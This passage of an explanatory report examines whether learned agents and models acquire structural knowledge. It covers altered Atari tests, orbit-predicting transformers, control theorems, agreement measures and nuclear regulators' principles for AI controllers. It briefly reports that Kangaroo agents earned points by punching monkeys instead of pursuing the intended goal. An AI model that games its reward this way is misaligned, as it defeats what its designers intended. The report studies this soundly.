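| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
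| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA coped best among the standard agents, and it still lost more than half of its performance in ten of them. To compare games with different scales, the researchers subtracted the score of random play and calculated

change = (altered score − original score) / original score.

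For the frozen opponent in Pong, this gives −86% for DQN and +55% for people. But people went from −15 to −12, while DQN finished at −15. The percentages make beginners who improved slightly look very different from an expert agent whose score collapsed, although both were playing badly by the end.

People may also have improved because they played the altered version last, after more practice, and no group played the original twice for comparison. They could also learn from the score during their 15 minutes with the altered game, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. These differences may make the gap between agents and people look larger than it is, but they don't explain why most agents no longer crossed a road when the cars stopped.

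The agents failed for different reasons. In Breakout, a version of PPO that received only black-and-white masks of the objects' positions scored 259 in the ordinary game and 256 with the red paddle and ball. The ordinary agent therefore failed after the colour change because it could not recognise the objects, and its failure is little evidence of whether it knew how they behave. In Freeway, the version with masks fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped, so difficulty with colours cannot explain that failure.

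In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points, and their scores collapsed. The agents had learned a different goal from the one people assume, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether they could have climbed.

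Passing a single test can also be misleading. In Freeway, IMPALA did well when the cars were stopped, but its score fell to 11 in another version where the cars stopped at the edge. PPO did poorly with the cars stopped but scored 39 in the other version. If the researchers had run only one of these tests, they would have concluded that only one agent knew how to cross a road, and which agent would have depended on the test they chose.

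### Later tests of Atari agents

Some newer agents contain a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, but they can evidently play well even when that model is too inaccurate to train a new player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the world models of five successful agents and trained new policies inside them. In four of the five cases, the return fell by more than 29 points out of a possible range of 42. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the researchers trained only one copy of each agent.

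*JAXtari* (2026) makes tests on altered games easier to run. It rebuilds Atari games as editable code, so researchers can change a rule directly instead of searching for the right place in the console's memory.

### A model that predicts orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

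F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses cannot, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is, and still about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

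### The inductive-bias probe

Accurate predictions cannot show which kind of knowledge the model has, because Kepler's ellipses would also produce them. Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how the model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. Many answers fit a few examples, so the model must fill in the rest by treating some situations as alike. Its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another is its inductive bias.

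One of their simpler cases shows how the method works. An object moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same position, so a model that keeps track of position should treat the two sequences alike.

1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train a copy of the model to predict the label from 100 example sequences.
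3. The copy predicts labels for new sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 trained copies.
5. They measure how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and how well they distinguish sequences that end in different places.

Both measures range from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect performance). The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though its top predictions in the original task were always legal moves. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

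For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are weighted sums of these quantities. For two moments x and x′, the researchers calculated

I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²,

where m(x) is the prediction of one trained copy and the average runs over all 100 copies. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two moments as alike. The researchers calculated the same quantity for an "oracle" that received the true state. If the transformer generalised from Newton's quantities, its values would match the oracle's. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

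### Asking the model for forces

The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded points, and the model predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance.

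A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the model might have failed because it could not work out the mass from the path. To address this, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from every test orbit. The masses do not change along an orbit, so if the force is 4 units at one distance, it must be 1 unit at twice that distance, whatever the masses are. The model still did not recover the law. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

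As a check on the method, they gave the same examples to an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The oracle received the masses and distances directly, whereas the transformer had to extract them from a list of positions. The check therefore shows only that the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the right quantities.

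Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the task. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and newer models may do better.

The board game Othello makes it easier to see what a model learns instead. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models had kept roughly as much information about the board as predicting the next move requires.

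But a model that scores low on the probe may still have learned something useful about the board. In the same study, training on moves raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more pieces. The probe measures what a model generalises from by default, and the model may contain other information that it can use after more training.

### Why the model did not find Newton's law

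Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must choose which world model to test for, so a failed test does not show what the model learned instead. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an answer for orbit predictors in *From Kepler to Newton*.

They trace part of the failure to how the original model received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval like a separate word. The model had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours and did so only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances or forces.

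Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise during training to stop small errors from growing, and varied how many earlier positions the model could use. They then used probes like those used on AlphaZero to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. A perfect reading has an R² of 1.

| Earlier positions available | Reading of the force (R²) | Reading of the ellipse (R²) |
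|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given a long history apparently fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the model given a short one calculated something close to Newton's force. The long-history model made more accurate predictions, so anyone selecting for accuracy would have chosen the less Newtonian model.

The equation of motion suggests why a short history has this effect. Over a small time step Δt,

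next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

To predict accurately, a model given only two positions must work out the acceleration, which is proportional to force. Researchers who look for the force inside such a model are therefore almost certain to find it.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model would adapt to a change in gravity, because every simulated sun had the same pull. A model can work out a planet's location and speed from two positions, but it needs a third to work out the acceleration. If the sun became heavier, the model given two positions could not detect the change and would keep applying the old force. The model given 100 positions would at least have the information to adjust. A probe can therefore find the right physical quantity in a model that would fail an altered-system test.

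### Whether altered-system tests are fair

People come to an altered game with years of experience with roads, ladders and other games. An agent trained only on ordinary Pong earns the same points whether it relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle, so nothing in its training favors the ball. Its failure may reflect narrow training, and a person with equally narrow experience might fail too.

Narrow training is a serious objection to the claim that a learning method cannot acquire structural knowledge, because the method may never have had the chance. It is a weaker objection when the question is whether a finished controller has that knowledge, because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle will miss the ball when the opponent stops, whatever training led it to play that way.

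A test can fail to reveal knowledge that even a finished controller has, as happened with the red paddle in Breakout. Suppose an agent with structural knowledge would fail a test 60% of the time because the screen looks unfamiliar, and an agent without it would fail 95% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability of structural knowledge only to 39%, while a pass raises it to 89%. To make failure more informative, researchers have to design tests that agents with the knowledge are less likely to fail.

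One way is to keep everything on the screen familiar and change only how things are related, as freezing the opponent in Pong does. Another is to show that a learner can pass the test with the same information. The Pong agent that trained without seeing its opponent shows this, and so does the Schema Network, at least for learners that receive a list of objects.

Training on many different systems directly addresses the problem of narrow training. The orbit model trained on 10 million solar systems, so a lack of variety is a less likely cause of its failure, although the way it received positions may still have limited it. In the mirrored-start reactor test, training included both starting positions, which made the test fair but left no new situation to test. Variety does not guarantee success, since KataGo trained on many ring attacks and still lost to new ones.

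The kind of variety also matters. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes changes to the map, the mode (such as new rules or objectives) and the whole game. Training on many maps gives an agent some preparation for another map, but not for a new rule.

To compare agents fairly with people, researchers could use only first attempts at the altered game, before people have learned from it, or give the agents some practice as well. They can also make prior knowledge less useful. The same survey describes an experiment in which Lowe and Keemink (2026) consistently renamed every term in the card game Slay the Spire before language models played it. The rules stayed the same, so the renaming would not have affected a player who worked only from the rules. The experiment showed that the models' performance depended partly on what they already knew about the game.

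## What behaviour alone can reveal: theorems and measures

Testing a policy in altered systems takes a good simulator and careful design. Researchers could skip these tests if a controller had to learn how the system works in order to do its job well. Some of the theorems that appear to support this idea use a very weak definition of "model", and the others hold under conditions that most reactor controllers do not meet.

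### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. Call the event s, the response r and the outcome z. A fixed rule ψ determines the outcome of each combination, z = ψ(r, s), and each event has a fixed probability. The regulator may choose its responses at random. It counts as optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy,

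H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × ln p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's events:

r = h(s).

The regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator sometimes responds to one event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards the response with the more common outcome, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest.

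Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's events. The rule "hot means in, cold means out" is a model in this weak sense because it assigns one rod movement to each coolant temperature. The controller needs no information about why inserting rods cools the water. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the function may even be trivial. A controller that shut the reactor down whatever happened would have perfectly predictable outcomes, so it would count as both an optimal regulator and a model.

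The theorem also proves less than its title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only some good regulators, not every one. Conant and Ashby themselves accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

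Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They write the state of the controller as x and the state of its surroundings as y, and choose a set of good pairs (x, y), such as those where a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The controller succeeds if the combined system can start somewhere in this set and never leave it. An observer can then treat each controller state x as a belief about the surroundings, for example that y is one of the states that can accompany x while regulation continues. Sensor readings move the controller to a new state, which updates the belief.

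However, the belief may be trivial. A controller with only one internal state always has the same belief, whatever its sensors detect. The belief also depends on the observer, who chooses what counts as good. Since every successful controller has a model in this sense, having one does not show whether a controller has structural knowledge or only a simple rule that works.

### Integral control and the internal model principle

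Control engineers have a more specific result. Suppose a disturbance steadily heats the coolant while a controller tries to hold it at a target temperature. If e is the temperature error, d the heating from the disturbance and u the cooling from the controller, both in degrees per minute, then

rate of change of e = d − u.

A proportional controller sets u = K × e. With K = 0.5 and d = 1, the temperature settles 2° above the target, because the controller needs an error of 2° to produce enough cooling. An integral term removes this error. The controller adds up the error over time in a running total z and sets

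u = K × e + L × z.

While the coolant is too hot, the total z keeps growing and so does the cooling. The temperature can settle only when the error e is zero and L × z equals the disturbance d. With L = 0.1 and d = 1, z settles at 10. If d increases to 1.5, z rises to 15 and e returns to zero.

Once the coolant is at its target, the error e is zero, whatever the size of the disturbance. The controller must still supply exactly enough cooling to cancel the disturbance, so some part of the controller has to produce a constant output without any input. The running total of the error does this, since it stops changing when e is zero and can stay at any value. Engineers call this total an internal model of a constant disturbance.

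A controller with u fixed at 1 would also hold the target if the disturbance were always exactly 1, but it would fail as soon as anything changed. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, therefore required control to keep working after small changes in the system. For linear systems, they proved that the controller must then receive the error as feedback and contain a model of the signals it has to handle. Some such requirement is necessary because, as Sontag notes in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, a system whose output stays at zero whatever the input needs no model.

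More complicated disturbances require more complicated models. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes how engineers extended the principle from constant signals to others. If the heating rises by c every minute, the controller above always lags with an error of c / L, and it needs a second running total to eliminate that error. If the disturbance follows a daily sine wave, the controller needs a component that oscillates once a day.

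These are all models of the disturbance and contain nothing about neutrons, xenon or boiling water. Sontag finds the same kind of running total in equations for the bacterium *E. coli*, whose receptor activity returns to its usual level after a lasting change in a chemical's concentration. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), the "model" is a correspondence that a theorist draws between two systems, and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

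The principle helps explain why simple PID controllers, which include an integral term, did so well against learned policies in the cold-shutdown study. But a controller can also keep the wrong quantity exactly at its target. At Three Mile Island, an integral controller for the pressuriser's water level would have cut the emergency injection, as the operators did, and kept cutting it while the level stayed high.

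### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt come much closer to structural knowledge, because their theorems concern agents that cope with changes in the system. They represent the system as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. Researchers change the system by intervening on its variables, for example by removing a disease from some patients. They tell the agent what they changed but do not let it practise in the new system. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

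If the regret is zero for every such change, one can work out all the causal links and probabilities that affect the agent's score from its decisions, except in some finely balanced systems. If the regret is small, one can still recover an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

Suppose a share p of patients have a disease, and a doctor scores a point for correctly judging whether a patient is ill without seeing any test results. Researchers then announce that they have cured everyone except a randomly chosen share q of the patients. The probability that a given patient is ill is now p × q, so the best judgement changes from "ill" to "healthy" when p × q falls to 0.5. If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8, even though the doctor never stated it. The proof uses many such switches to reconstruct the whole network.

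The theorems do not cover reactor control, because they assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the variables that determine its score. A diagnosis meets this assumption, but moving a control rod changes the reactor. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such tasks. The theorems also require the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, in every mixture. This condition is harder to meet in practice, and there are far more such interventions than anyone could test. Richens and Everitt also expect agents that handle fewer changes to reveal part of the network. If so, even a few tests on altered systems can provide evidence about the relationships that the researchers changed.

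### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction on control tasks and considers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the effects of actions must not change over time.

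A goal is either a series of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. Here, a failure rate of δ means that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be an estimate that researchers extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that they can always extract one with

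|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Together, these estimates form a world model, which one could use to simulate the environment.

The method is like asking a gambler to bet on whether a number will be over or under some value. Suppose an action works with probability 0.7. Researchers give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, by succeeding at most r times in ten tries or by succeeding more than r times in ten tries. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move.

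For r = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance and "at most six" has 35%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than six". For r = 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees only this switch can infer that the action's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point harder to locate and the estimate less accurate.

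With a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 10%, the error for this action is at most 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a depth of about 5,000, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the depth. The guarantee is particularly weak for rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of leading to some state, the same agent's estimate is guaranteed only to within 0.67 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is. A very capable agent could therefore have learned nothing about a valve that very occasionally sticks open.

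Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", and then carried out its choice perfectly, would succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance for any r, so a failure rate of one half is no evidence that the agent has learned the probability.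 Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master, although that number still grows exponentially with depth.

Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table with the right choice for every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also concerns new goals in the same environment, whereas structural knowledge includes coping with a changed environment, which Richens and colleagues show requires strictly more knowledge. In ordinary Pong, for example, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together. An agent could predict and plan well without learning which causes the other to move, but it would need to know this once researchers froze the paddle.

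### What the theorems guarantee for reactor controllers

The rod-moving language model issues one command from one starting position, and then the run ends. Its goal has a single step, so n is 1 and the bound is infinite.

Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Suppose inserting the rods cools the water 90% of the time and leaving them alone cools it 20% of the time. An agent that wants cooler water inserts the rods, but it would do the same if the chances were 30% and 10%. Its choice depends only on which action is more likely to cool the water, so an observer cannot work out either probability.

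The rod-moving model may still have learned something about the reactor. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same command, each accurate command shows that the model has stored a way to reach that target from that start. Success at many targets is evidence that it has stored a detailed table of commands, or a formula that produces the same commands. It is not evidence that the model has learned what other commands would do, or what the same command would do from a different start. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss knowledge an agent has, and that researchers may find it by other means, such as the concept probes used on AlphaZero.

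The reactor agents trained by trial and error take many actions in a row, but most pursue one fixed objective, whereas the theorem requires success at many. Real reactors also break its other assumptions. A melted core cannot return to normal operation, so some states cannot be reached from others. The effect of a rod movement in a given state changes over months as fuel burns up and boron concentration falls, unless the state description includes both. Operators also cannot always observe the full state, as Three Mile Island showed.

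Training on long and varied goals could bring a controller closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Developers might ask it to reduce power to 80%, hold it there while xenon builds up, and return to full power with bank D above a chosen height. They could then change the order or the targets. Reliable success at many such goals would be much stronger evidence than success at single commands, even if it fell short of the conditions.

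### Correcting agreement for chance

Since the theorems offer so little for present controllers, researchers who have only a policy's behaviour need to choose carefully which parts of it to count. Suppose two policies each make the right choice 95% of the time when there are two options. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree with probability

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement:

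κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the policies agree 92% of the time, κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Raw agreement can look impressive even when kappa is low. For example, the AI Clinician agreed with doctors on vasopressors 58% of the time, but unrelated policies would have agreed about as often, so its kappa was close to zero.

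Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare people with neural networks that recognise images. They calculated it only from whether each answer was right or wrong, and called the result error consistency. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. People tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as other people, and networks shared mistakes with each other even more. But between people and networks, kappa was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects. People and networks recognised objects in very different ways despite their similar accuracy.

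*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) applies the measure to 45 newer models. One of them, SigLIP, was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its correct answers and people's accuracy on each picture was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore outperform people and still tend to get different pictures wrong.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple interpretation of kappa for two policies with equal accuracy. A kappa of 0.16 is the value expected if one policy copied the other's answer 16% of the time and otherwise answered independently. Two policies can also reach this value without any copying, for instance if a noisy sensor makes the same cases hard for both.

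Estimates of kappa are also very uncertain when mistakes are rare. In 1,000 decisions, the two policies above would each make 50 mistakes. They would share two or three by chance, and 10 if they agreed 92% of the time. In 100 decisions, the same agreement would mean one shared mistake, but unrelated policies would also share at least one mistake in more than a fifth of such tests. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they re-examined published comparisons, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

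Even a kappa of 1 would not show that two policies work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list by different methods.

### Which decisions are informative

A teacher who suspects copying looks for shared wrong answers, because two students who both studied will share most of the right ones. For the same reason, mistakes that a controller shares with operators help show whether it imitated them. In the Three Mile Island thought experiment, a policy with structural knowledge had a 10% chance of cutting the injection during a leak, and a policy that imitated the operators had a 95% chance. If a policy cuts the injection, the probability that it has structural knowledge falls from 50% to about 10%.

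If a policy makes the same mistake as operators but never trained on their actions, this suggests that it relies on the same misleading cue, such as the pressuriser's water level. It would then have learned a superficial pattern on its own, as Go programs did when they independently learned to misjudge rings of stones.

Identical mistakes can also happen by chance, especially with few options. With only two, policies that are both wrong always give the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency to language models and estimates chance agreement by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the remaining options. But if one wrong option is especially tempting, unrelated models will often both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates chance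 agreement separately for each question, using other models' answers. On one benchmark, the expected rate at which two wrong answers matched was 0.81. *HumanDec* (2026) examines particular visual mistakes, such as a person calling a blurred bear a dog, and compares how well models predict them.

If two valves control pressure equally well, an agent gains nothing by choosing the one that operators use. Suppose researchers trained ten agents separately, without operator data, and all ten chose the operators' valve. If each agent chose at random, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000. The result would suggest that something in the reward, the simulator or the output format favoured that valve, or that the valves were not equally good. If the agents had been trained on operator data, imitation would be the obvious explanation. AlphaZero's four networks split evenly in the Ruy Lopez opening,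 which is closer to what one would expect from a real tie.

A policy gives the best evidence of structural knowledge when it departs from the experts' rule in a case where the rule is wrong, and does better. Imitation cannot easily explain such a departure, but a different crude rule, such as never reducing injection, might.

| Situation | What the policy does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
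| Only one action works | Takes it, like the operators | Basic competence |
| Several actions work equally well | Nearly always chooses the operators' action | Imitation, or a preference built into the design |
| The operators' rule fails | Makes the same mistake | Imitation, or reliance on the same cue |
| The operators' rule fails | Chooses a better action | Structural knowledge, or another rule that happens to fit |

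Measuring agreement across all these decisions together can favour the policy that reflects less domain knowledge. Suppose that of 1,000 decisions, 940 have only one workable action, 40 are ties between two actions, and 20 are cases where the operators' rule fails. A policy that imitates the operators perfectly agrees with them every time. A policy that always acts well agrees in the 940, in about half of the ties and in none of the last 20, or 96% overall.

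Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test cases so that people get half of them right. For the pressuriser, researchers could use equal numbers of leaks and real surpluses, all with a high level. Operators who follow the old rule always stop injecting, so they are right half the time.

| Policy | Accuracy | Kappa with the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the operators | 50% | 1 |
| Never reduces injection | 50% | −1 |
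| Tosses a coin | 50% | About 0 |
| Also considers pressure and boiling point | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy and kappa together distinguish all four policies, though accuracy alone cannot separate the first three, nor kappa the last two. The policy that acts correctly in every case has a kappa of zero because it shares none of the operators' mistakes.

This measure needs a standard of correctness independent of the operators. A reactor simulator can provide one by running both choices, but hospital records cannot.

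### What nuclear regulators ask for

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out principles for everyone who develops or uses such systems, and states that they are neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). A developer who follows them would therefore still have to satisfy each country's existing rules to get a learned controller approved.

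A briefing by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) lists the paper's main headings as the use of existing safety and security engineering principles, human and organisational factors, AI system architecture, lifecycle management, and documentation of safety and security. None concerns agreement with operators. NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper also discusses how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails.

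How much weight agreement with operators deserves depends on whether a program advises them or acts on its own. If it only suggests valve positions, an operator can reject a bad suggestion. High agreement may then show that the program is practical to work with, but it is a poor measure of the program's value, because the program is most useful when it disagrees and is right. If a program moves control rods itself, one rare mistake may matter more than all its agreement on ordinary days.

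Agreement could also matter, more modestly, for human factors. NucNet reports that the regulators want "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI systems. Operators may find it easier to supervise a controller that usually acts as they would, because unusual behaviour then stands out. But that familiarity could also lead them to trust it in situations where it has not been shown to work. Developers could examine both effects on a training simulator by giving the controller a fault and measuring how soon crews notice and take over.

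On *Externally Focused*, a page about its cooperation with other regulators, the NRC has continued to present the 2024 paper as part of its international work. Existing engineering practice is a better guide to the evidence a learned rod controller might need. Engineers base the insertion limits for control banks on accident calculations, not on where operators usually keep the rods. They could analyse a learned controller in the same way, by assuming it makes the worst movement its hardware allows and checking whether separate protection systems would still keep the core safe. If so, the safety case would depend much less on what the controller had learned.
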